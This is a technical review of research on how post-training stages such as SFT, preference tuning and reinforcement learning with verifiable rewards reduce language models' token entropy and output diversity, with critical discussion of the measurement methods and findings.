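The exponent in the branching factor is the entropy per token, or entropy rate. The branching factor is 2 for a model that chooses evenly between two tokens at every step, and 1 for a model that is certain at every step. Because the entropy is averaged over steps, the branching factor doesn't show which steps involve a choice. For example, a model that chooses evenly between two tokens at each of two steps has the same branching factor as one that chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step and is certain at the second.

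An exact calculation would need every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 with a top-p cut-off of 90%. For short answers, they average the entropy across all steps. For longer answers, this takes too much memory, so they average −log p over the sampled tokens.

This shortcut works because entropy is the expected value of −log p. At each step, the sampled token's −log p deviates from the entropy by zero on average, whatever text came before. Deviations at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their average over N tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread was small enough for practical use within roughly 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues recommend switching to the shortcut at a length between 20 and 50 tokens. They then average over the 50 answers, take the exponential, and average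 the results over prompts.

The estimate rose as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, so they treat the absolute values as lower bounds and trust the ratios between models more. They also warn against comparing raw values across model families, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces takes fewer steps to cover the same text.

Like any truncation, the 90% cut-off can hide a fall in entropy, but it can also exaggerate one. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 before training, and 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04 after it. The full entropy falls by 0.15 nats. With the cut-off, it falls from 0.34 nats to zero, because only the top token remains after training.

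### How far entropy falls

Across tasks that included multiple-choice questions, news writing and stories, the base models' branching factor was roughly 2 to 5 times that of the post-trained models. At the first positions of an answer, it sometimes fell by a factor of ten after post-training, from about 12 to about 1.2, which corresponds to a fall in entropy from 2.5 to 0.2 nats. Prompts made of random strings had the largest average ratio, about 10. The falls were smallest overall in OLMo 2, an open model family with published checkpoints from each training stage. In the Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

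The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the model's own text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. Because this happened in both kinds of model, post-training isn't the source of the decline, although it lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

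The size of the gap depends heavily on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 on science questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its Instruct version had 1.28. A user who samples at low temperature may therefore see little of the difference that the 2-to-5 figure describes.

Base models also lose more accuracy than their post-trained versions when the temperature rises. Moving from a temperature of 0.6 with a 90% cut-off to a temperature of 1 with no cut-off reduced the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the Instruct version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to post-trained models having fewer plausible alternatives. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less stable, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%, but its base model fell further, from 54.0% to 37.0%.

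### A few words can lower a base model's entropy

Post-training could lower entropy by making the model more certain everywhere, or by steering it towards openings after which the base model was already fairly certain about what comes next. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested it with a method called nudging.

The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word, and the base model continued from there. Most of these words came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly, but still substantially, on MMLU.

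The base model's weights stayed the same, so it must already have been able to produce the low-entropy continuations. Yang and colleagues infer that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin with stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead to these continuations. Their inference is more plausible because inserting random tokens didn't lower the branching factor.

But the experiment doesn't show that post-training works only in this way. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, and those words could determine the content of the answer as well as its style. For example, if the base model gives two names similar probabilities, supplying the first word of one also makes the next tokens easier to predict. A cleaner test would give the base model and its post-trained version the same opening and continuation. If post-training mainly changes openings, their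 entropies should be nearly equal after the opening.

### Which stage lowers entropy most

Few developers publish checkpoints between training stages, so the evidence on individual stages covers a handful of models. Yang and colleagues used story writing to measure OLMo 2 and a public pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured token entropy directly in Zephyr, a model built from Mistral-7B by SFT and then DPO.

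In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of finished answers instead. They used Olmo 3, which has separate Think and Instruct versions at the 7B size, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They then used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between these lists.

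| Model | Measure | Change in SFT | Change in preference tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| RLHFlow pipeline | Branching factor | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 | Yang and colleagues |
| Zephyr | Token entropy (nats) | 1.175 to 1.055 | 1.055 to 0.776 | Liu |
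| Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning (% of base) | −62 | −4 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning (% of base) | −38 | −23 | Karouzos and colleagues |

Both stages lowered the measure in every row, but neither consistently accounted for most of the fall. The stage with the larger effect differed even between the two sizes of OLMo 2. The story test used only 11 plots, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other prompts. In the RLHFlow pipeline, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, both ended at 2.17. An iterative form of DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest answers, lowered the measure less.

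Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data help determine at which stage the loss occurs. Think's SFT data consisted of reasoning traces from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Think lost most of its variety in SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so Instruct's 38% loss combines a first round that removed 62% and a second that restored part of it. The second round still shows that SFT on broader data can increase variety in a model that has lost much of it.

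The final reinforcement learning stage raised average variety by only 4 points in Olmo 3 Think and lowered it by only 5 in Olmo 3 Instruct. Versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety. SFT and DPO therefore caused nearly all of the loss in Think and Instruct.

*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* argues that an entropy bonus during reinforcement learning often helps only marginally, because SFT has already lowered entropy. Adding a uniform entropy bonus to SFT reduced average accuracy from 51.3% to 50.4%, while a bonus restricted to the top 20% of tokens by entropy raised it to 52.3%. A uniform bonus also raises entropy at positions that have only one sensible next token, which adds errors.

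Further fine-tuning of an already post-trained model doesn't have to cause another large drop in entropy. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the differences for Llama were modest, though one training variant, DFT, lowered entropy more often than the others.

### First-token entropy under a preference reward

Reinforcement learning can also use preferences, through a reward model that scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) tracked entropy during this kind of training. The experiment trained an SFT version of Pythia 2.8B for six epochs with GRPO, using ArmoRM as the reward model and a penalty to discourage the model from moving too far from its SFT version.

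After each epoch, Tomihari measured the entropy of the first answer token for 500 prompts. Only the prompt precedes that token, so every checkpoint receives the same input. Entropy fell with every epoch, and a second reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, also lowered it. However, this covers only one position per answer, and the branching factor results suggest that the first positions may change more than the rest.

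Tomihari attributes the fall in entropy mainly to high-reward data. Tomihari split a dataset in half by reward and trained on each half for one epoch. First-token entropy then averaged 1.516 in the high-reward group and 2.439 in the low-reward group. The paper gives no starting values, so some of the gap may have existed before training.

The proposed mechanism is a concrete case of the coupling between contexts that the formulas for a single position leave out. The model's last layer multiplies a list of features φ, computed from the preceding text, by a matrix W to produce the logits. Suppose an update to W rewards token k after text i. The logits after another text j then change by

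δz = α(φᵢ · φⱼ)(eₖ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the list of token probabilities after text i. If the two lists of features point in similar directions, the product φᵢ · φⱼ is positive and token k gains the most after text j as well. In the SFT version of Pythia, the features of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, and the lowest value was 0.25. Rewarding an opening word for one prompt therefore also promotes it for other prompts.

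This explains how a preference can spread, but not why entropy falls. As in the single-position case, entropy falls when tokens that are already likely tend to get higher rewards.

Tomihari also compared the best of N sampled answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning. The gap in reward narrowed as N increased. Part of the improvement therefore came from raising the probability of good answers that the SFT model could already produce. The answers to a prompt also became more alike in meaning and style during training.

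### Random choices after different openings

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied how post-training changes a model's whole distribution over a small set of answers. They used 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die, picking a digit or naming a prime number below 50. For each task, they started the model's reply with each of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and sampled until they had 2,000 valid answers per opening. They did this for four checkpoints each of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final Instruct model.

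The base models' choices depended strongly on the opening. When asked for a digit, a base model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, the distributions were nearly the same across openings and closely matched one of the base model's 100 distributions.

Samanta and colleagues call this one the seed. They define it as the base distribution with the lowest average distance from the SFT distributions, where distance is the mean squared difference between probabilities. To check whether the SFT distributions really gather around it, they use the ratio

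r = (largest distance from the seed to any SFT distribution) / (largest distance from the seed to any base distribution)

A low ratio means all the SFT distributions are close to the seed while at least one base distribution is far from it. The ratio fell sharply at SFT.

In the later stages, the distributions moved slightly away from the seed's exact shape but concentrated on its most likely answers. To measure this concentration, Samanta and colleagues took the smallest set of answers that held 90% of the seed's probability and calculated how much probability each checkpoint gave to that set. This probability rose to about 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. If the base model's average were 60%, for example, a ratio of 1.43 would bring it to 86%.

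Random integers from 1 to 500 were the exception. The distance ratio still fell at SFT, but the probability mass on the seed's main answers went down instead of up. Samanta and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which their measures handle badly. Sampling noise probably contributes too. If 2,000 samples were spread evenly over 500 numbers, each number would appear four times on average, give or take two by chance, making it hard to tell which numbers belong to the top 90%.

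They found no seed for two open-ended tasks, naming random colours and giving one-word metaphors for time. For these tasks they used the average SFT distribution instead and found that later stages concentrated probability on its main answers. This result supports the claim about the later stages but doesn't test whether SFT selected something already present in the base model.

The selection claim has a weakness in the main tasks too, because Samanta and colleagues chose the seed after seeing the SFT results, and one of the 100 varied distributions may be close to the result by chance. The ratio also depends on the single most distant base distribution, so one unusual opening can lower it. Predicting the seed before SFT would be much stronger evidence, and they list this as future work.

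They also found that a seed from one family's base model fitted the other family's later checkpoints, which suggests the result depends more on the task and the data than on the particular model. However, the Allen Institute for AI developed both post-training pipelines and based OLMo 2's on the Tulu 3 recipe, so the two families aren't fully independent.

### Does this amount to a phase transition?

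Samanta and colleagues compare post-training to crystallization. The base model is the liquid, SFT organises the material around a seed crystal, and preference tuning lets the crystal settle. They present this as an analogy that could suggest new experiments.

The phase transition analogy fits the order of events, but four checkpoints can't show whether the collapse was abrupt, as Samanta and colleagues describe it. A phase transition is a sharp change when a condition, such as temperature, crosses a threshold. SFT consists of many updates, and the study measured the distributions only once before them and once after. The distributions could have converged within a few dozen updates or gradually throughout the stage, and both would produce the same plot.

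Checkpoints from within SFT would show how quickly the distributions converge. If the convergence is sudden, researchers could test whether its timing depends on the learning rate or the data mix. The present results also fit a simpler explanation, that SFT teaches the model to follow the instruction largely regardless of how the opening is worded, so all 100 openings become versions of the same request.

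### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

The random-choice study measures something that token entropy alone can't detect. Let X be a prompt or opening picked at random and Y the model's answer. The total variety of the answers then splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

The first part, H(Y | X), measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the distribution of answers differs from prompt to prompt.

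Token entropy captures only the first part. For a given prompt, the entropy of whole answers is the sum of the token entropies at each position, averaged over the model's own answers. The branching factor expresses the same quantity per token.

Suppose a base model picks 7 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1 after one opening, and the reverse after another. If training makes it choose evenly after both openings, token entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The opening no longer affects the choice, but the pooled answers are as varied as before. So the convergence that Samanta and colleagues found at SFT doesn't by itself imply a fall in token entropy. The later concentration on a few answers is more directly connected to lower entropy.

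The same distinction matters for prompts that ask different things. A model that always starts its answers with "Sure" has a first-token entropy of zero, and so does a model that starts its answers to 100 prompts with 100 different words but gives each word a probability of 1. Only the first model repeats itself across prompts, and measuring that requires comparing answers to different prompts. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety both within and across prompts.

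Even within one prompt, token entropy includes variation in wording that may not change the meaning. Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of only 1.2 corresponds to 1.2²⁰⁰, or about 7 quadrillion, equally likely texts, many of which could make the same point. Conversely, a single uncertain token can decide between two different answers while adding little to the average entropy. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between the branching factor and a common measure of varied vocabulary was strongly positive for some models and tasks and strongly negative for others.

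Liu directly compares entropy and meaning. After DPO, Zephyr still had 66% of its base model's token entropy. Liu also sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten fell into one group of similar answers. The share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The other 96% of questions still produced more than one group after DPO, though Liu describes the change as a collapse. The share rose much more in Qwen3-14B, from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the post-trained version, but was only 0.5% in Tulu 3. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. In another test on TruthfulQA, the share was 40% when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs and 79% when Liu grouped them by numerical representations of meaning.

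In Olmo 3, variety of wording and variety of meaning sometimes moved in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that on creative writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so these scores would probably be higher at a temperature of 1. Making Think answer without its usual reasoning text didn't restore the lost variety in any task category.

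Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this part by remeasuring variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing incorrect programs.

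## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers does to entropy and to single tokens

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can drive a model's average token-level entropy close to zero, but it leaves most of the model's predictions on a given text almost unchanged. Even before this training, a model is nearly certain at most positions in a mathematical solution, so a minority of uncertain positions accounts for most of the average entropy.

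Entropy falls most clearly when RLVR starts from a base model. In Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, RLVR came after SFT and DPO, which had already removed much of the variety in the answers.

### Entropy collapse

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps produced 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%.

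*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, attributes the collapse to the self-reinforcing loop described earlier, in which each update narrows the distribution that the next one samples from. Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy, so the collection is wrong to claim that making a successful token more likely lowers entropy by definition. The loop lowers entropy only if likely tokens earn most of the rewards. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between probability and advantage was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, so easy problems probably push entropy down faster.

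In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues tested what else affects how fast entropy falls in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Making four GRPO updates on each batch of sampled answers instead of one made entropy fall faster and increased the reward on the training problems, but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than 1%. Smaller and less varied training sets also led to lower entropy, but a model trained on about 600 problems was nearly as accurate as one trained on 17,000.

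### The fitted relation between entropy and score

Cui and colleagues found that one curve described how accuracy changed with entropy in each of their runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on the test problems, H is the average token-level entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. (A summary box in the paper puts b inside the exponent, but the ceiling they derive, b − a, follows only from the version above.)

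Since exp(H) is the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, the relation means that accuracy rises by *a* points each time that number falls by one. With invented constants of *a* = 15 and *b* = 55, accuracy would be 14% at an entropy of 1 nat, 30% at 0.5 nats and 38% at 0.1 nats. It would reach its maximum of 40% at zero entropy, because entropy cannot fall any further.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the constants a and b depended on the training data and changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, so Cui and colleagues concluded that the constants depend on the model and the data but not on the algorithm.

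They also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The average error at the final step was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. This is impressive, but it is a weaker test than it seems. If these runs followed the average pattern, about three quarters of the change had already happened in the steps used for fitting, which left only the flat end of the curve to predict.

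The good fit also doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Accuracy and entropy both changed quickly at first and slowly later, and a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many pairs of quantities that change this way.

### Later tests of the relation

Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy by keeping entropy near its starting level. They measured entropy on 1,000 training prompts before training and used that value as a floor. When entropy was below the floor, they added an entropy bonus to the training objective and gradually increased its weight. They switched the bonus off when entropy was above the floor and reduced the weight it would have when next switched on.

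Entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept rising and eventually exceeded that of the run without the bonus. Cui and colleagues claim their relation only for runs without entropy control, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that the ceiling of b − a doesn't limit what the model can learn from the data.

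Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and test results. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always rose as entropy fell, as the fitted relation implies for a single run. In the table, "average accuracy" is taken over 64 answers to each problem, and "solved at least once" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64.

| Test | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with share solved at least once |
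|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Entropy has a strong negative correlation with average accuracy only on the coding test, even though the model trained only on mathematics. On the five mathematics tests, higher entropy went with a larger share of problems solved at least once, as one would expect if entropy helps a model find different solutions.

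Cui and colleagues also say that the relation may not be universal, because studies with other models or with training answers from another source found different patterns. It is safest to apply it only to runs that use GRPO or a similar algorithm without entropy control, where it helps estimate when further training will stop improving performance.

### Raising the upper clipping bound

The most common way to prevent collapse changes a limit that GRPO and PPO place on each token. For each token, with the probability ratio r and the advantage A from GRPO's step size, training maximises

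min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A)

where the clip function keeps r between the two bounds. The ratio r starts at 1 and changes as the model makes several updates on the same batch. Once a rewarded token's ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, that token no longer contributes to the gradient. Once a penalised token's ratio falls below 1 − ε_low, the same happens.

Both settings are usually 0.2. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 then stops being pushed up at about 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to exceed 1.08, which is impossible, so the bound never affects it. The upper bound therefore limits the rewarded updates that would raise entropy, but doesn't affect many of those that lower it.

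DAPO, the training recipe in one of the comparisons by Meng and colleagues, uses a change called clip-higher, which raises ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves ε_low at 0.2. The change makes little difference in a single batch, but the effect compounds. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises to the bound in each of ten batches, it reaches about 0.06 with the old setting and 0.12 with the new one.

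In experiments by Jin and colleagues, entropy rose during training with clip-higher, rather than collapsing. When they instead raised ε_low to 0.28, entropy collapsed the most, because training could then push unlikely tokens in wrong answers down further. Reducing ε_low to 0.12 made the collapse milder. With no clipping, entropy still fell, but it stayed higher than under every other setting except clip-higher.

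Other simple measures seem less effective. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. Cui and colleagues tried several weights for a fixed entropy bonus. Weights of 0.001 and below had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy over other baselines. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also stabilised entropy, but reduced accuracy.

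### Limiting high-covariance tokens

Cui and colleagues designed two methods that limit the tokens they hold responsible for the collapse. They give each sampled token a covariance score:

(log p − average log p) × (A − average A)

The averages include all tokens in the batch. The score is high for a likely token in a good answer and for an unlikely token in a bad one. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

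Clip-Cov randomly selects two in every 10,000 tokens from those with a score between 1 and 5 and removes their contribution to the gradient. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, two in 1,000 for the 7B model and two in 10,000 for the 32B model, and penalises changes in their probability. After entropy levelled off in the ordinary GRPO run, entropy in the KL-Cov run stayed more than ten times as high.

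The table gives unweighted averages over seven mathematics tests, along with two individual results for the larger model. The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 1.3 points, and in them KL-Cov scores slightly higher than Clip-Cov at 7B.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
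| Clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Clip-higher did well on the hard AIME problems but lost 7 points on the easier MATH-500. Cui and colleagues report that it raised accuracy at first but then became unstable.

They describe the high-covariance tokens mainly as likely tokens with a high advantage, but by their definition, the highest-ranked tokens must almost all be unlikely tokens in worse-than-average answers. With eight answers per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, an advantage can't be much larger than 2.6, so a score of 5.65 requires a log-probability at least 2.1 away from the average. A likely token can't be that far above the average unless the average is below −2.1, which would mean that the model typically gives its own tokens a probability below about 12%. Lowering the probability of those unlikely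 tokens causes squeezing, which moves probability to the token that is already most likely, so these methods may work largely by preventing squeezing.

Other researchers attribute entropy collapse to different tokens. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens in better-than-average answers are the main cause, and they control entropy by changing the weight of those tokens in the loss. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse only to tokens that appear in correct answers and already have a high probability under the model. When these tokens were left out of training, entropy rose in all three models tested, although it had fallen in the ordinary runs.

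Raising entropy by leaving out the updates for certain tokens shows that a method can control entropy, but not that those updates caused the collapse. When every answer earns the same reward, entropy stays level on average, because the decreases from rewarding likely tokens cancel the increases from rewarding unlikely ones. Leaving out the likely tokens would then make entropy rise, even though it was not collapsing. Leaving out penalties for unlikely tokens also raises entropy, whatever the original trend was.

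### Clipping by an entropy discriminator

A covariance score uses only the probability of the sampled token, so it is the same at two positions where that token is equally likely but the alternatives differ. Suppose a rewarded token has a probability of 0.2. If one other token has the remaining 0.8, one gradient step of size α raises entropy by about 0.35α. If 80 other tokens have 0.01 each, the same step lowers entropy by about 0.39α, because the rewarded token is already the most likely one.

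The token score S that Wang, Xie and colleagues derived for a full gradient step does distinguish them. It can serve as an entropy discriminator, which compares S with its average at that position, combines the result with the sign of the advantage, and drops the updates that would lower entropy most. Their experiments with positive-score and negative-score tokens show that selecting updates this way can raise or lower entropy. The method needs the probabilities of all tokens at each position, while the covariance methods need only the sampled token's probability.

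### When lower entropy improves accuracy

Some researchers lower entropy on purpose. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained 13,440 models and found that minimising entropy for ten steps on a single problem, without its answer, improved performance at least as much as methods using thousands of examples.

Training without reference answers can only make a model's most likely outputs more likely, because the training signal contains no information about which solution is right. This helps when the most likely answer is right more often than the alternatives. Stricter sampling settings have a similar effect without training, as the MMLU results for the base model Llama-3-70B showed. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model at its best temperature would show how much entropy minimisation adds.

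This result is compatible with the view that entropy collapse harms exploration. Ten steps are too few for a lack of new solutions to matter much. Cui and colleagues also found that most of the gain in their runs came while entropy was falling fastest. Low entropy should do more harm later, when the model needs to find solutions it rarely samples.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at over a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. It tended to be high for words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", and low for word endings and parts of formulas. The paper calls the tokens in the top 20% "forking tokens", because a different choice there can send the solution in another direction.

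They then set separate sampling temperatures for the two groups. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it worked much better at the forking tokens than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense. This may be why a uniform entropy bonus gives disappointing results in RLVR, as it did in SFT.

Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no relationship between the level and the model's accuracy. Average entropy is therefore a poor target in itself. Keeping it above zero helps in long runs, but no study here shows that more entropy is always better.

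### How few predictions change

Average entropy doesn't show which predictions have changed. *Sparse but Critical*, by Meng and colleagues from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the predictions of Qwen2.5-32B at each position with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning. Predictions changed noticeably at fewer than 17% of positions with DAPO and fewer than 2% with SimpleRL. On average, the changes were largest at the start of an answer, smaller in the middle, and slightly larger again near the end, where the model formats its result and stops.

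Meng and colleagues trained the same base model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for five epochs on 42,000 examples of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SFT strongly changed many more token positions than reinforcement learning did, and its changes were larger throughout the answers. It also made entropy much lower than in the base model.

Reinforcement learning also changed the weights less than SFT did. The measure is the sum of the absolute changes in all weights, divided by the summed sizes of the weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, this ratio was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 after SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0094 after SFT. Both methods used the same number of examples and training steps in this comparison.

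Meng and colleagues conclude that sparse change isn't a general feature of fine-tuning. Their experiment clearly supports this, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source, because SFT trained the model on another model's reasoning while reinforcement learning trained it on its own answers. SFT on correct answers written by the base model would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

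Across checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO, divergence from the base model grew faster at the most changed 1% and 5% of positions than at the rest. The set of changed positions came to resemble the final set slowly at first, then quickly near the end of training.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy. In the forward test, the base model writes the answer. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exceeds a threshold at some position, the researchers sample that one token from the trained model and let the base model continue from there. The reverse test inserts the base model's tokens into answers by the trained model. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 for Qwen2.5-32B.

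The table shows how many swaps it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The number in brackets is the average number of swapped tokens per answer.

| Test and trained model | Trained model's tokens inserted | Base model's accuracy | Base model's tokens inserted | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% (38) | 8.2% to over 25% | 5.0% (29) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
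| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% to over 44% | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% (13) | 5.3% to over 14% | 4.7% (31) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.5% (230) | about 5% to over 33% | 9.9% (181) | 32% to under 4.5% |

These figures exclude swaps in which both models chose the same token. With those swaps included, the trained SimpleRL model supplied 7.6% of the tokens in the forward test on AIME 2024, and the DAPO model supplied 11.9%.

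Some success was inevitable, because with a threshold of zero, every token would come from the trained model whenever the two distributions differed at all, and the forward test would reproduce that model exactly. The experiment shows how few swaps are enough, which theory alone wouldn't have predicted. Meng and colleagues prove that if the software swaps wherever the KL divergence exceeds ε, the KL divergence between whole answers by the mixed model and the trained model is at most ε times the average number of unswapped tokens. With ε = 0.03 and 900 unswapped tokens, the bound is 27 nats, which would allow the answers to be completely different.

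The choice of positions matters too. Inserting DAPO tokens at random positions instead raised accuracy only slowly as the number of replacements grew. When swapping stopped after a fixed number of tokens and the original model finished the solution, accuracy changed gradually as that number increased, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The gain therefore seems to come from many decisions along the solution rather than from one opening phrase.

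Most of the swapped tokens were plausible in context, and many pairs would look interchangeable to a human reader. The swaps had an effect because they led to different text afterward. A flip, meaning a change in the most likely token, is therefore hard to judge from the token alone.

Reverting tokens sometimes lowered accuracy below the base model's, as on AIME 2025 with SimpleRL. Some of the drop may therefore come from switching between two models in the middle of a solution, in addition to losing what the trained model had learned. On the same test, the forward mixture scored just over one point above the trained model's 12.7%, a difference that could be chance with 30 problems and 32 answers to each.

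The software runs the trained model at every position to decide where to swap, so the experiment uses everything the trained model learned about which decisions matter. It therefore doesn't show that a base model needs only 4% of RLVR.

### New tokens or a new order

At a changed position, RLVR usually promotes a token that the base model already ranked highly. Meng and colleagues looked at positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1. At around 30% of them, the base and trained models had the same top token, so training had changed the probabilities but not the greedy choice. At the rest, the top token changed. Over 80% of the top tokens after DAPO, and over 90% after SimpleRL, were among the base model's top three.

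At the positions DAPO changed, only about 5% of its top tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model. With SimpleRL, the share was close to zero. SFT promoted such unlikely tokens more often and moved tokens further up the ranking. RLVR mostly reverses or widens the logit margin between tokens that were already plausible candidates in the base model.

Rare promotions may still matter. DAPO produced more of them than SimpleRL and improved accuracy much more, though the two recipes differ in several other ways.

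Meng and colleagues then tested whether training works better when it concentrates on positions where the model's predictions are already changing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and adjusted each token's weight according to how much its prediction had changed since the answers were sampled. Giving more weight to the tokens whose predictions had changed most raised average accuracy on three tests from 42.5% to 45.1%, while favoring those whose predictions had changed least raised it to 44.9%. Because these opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment gives little support to the idea that the changed positions deserve extra weight.

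### Does RLVR act mainly on high-entropy tokens?

Wang, Yu and colleagues argue that forking tokens drive nearly all of the improvement from RLVR. They trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO but used gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with ordinary DAPO, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32B model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14B model, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8B model. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% made it much less accurate than training it with ordinary DAPO.

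It makes sense that leaving out updates at low-entropy positions has little effect. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, it almost always samples that token, and a reward raises the token's logit by only 0.01α.

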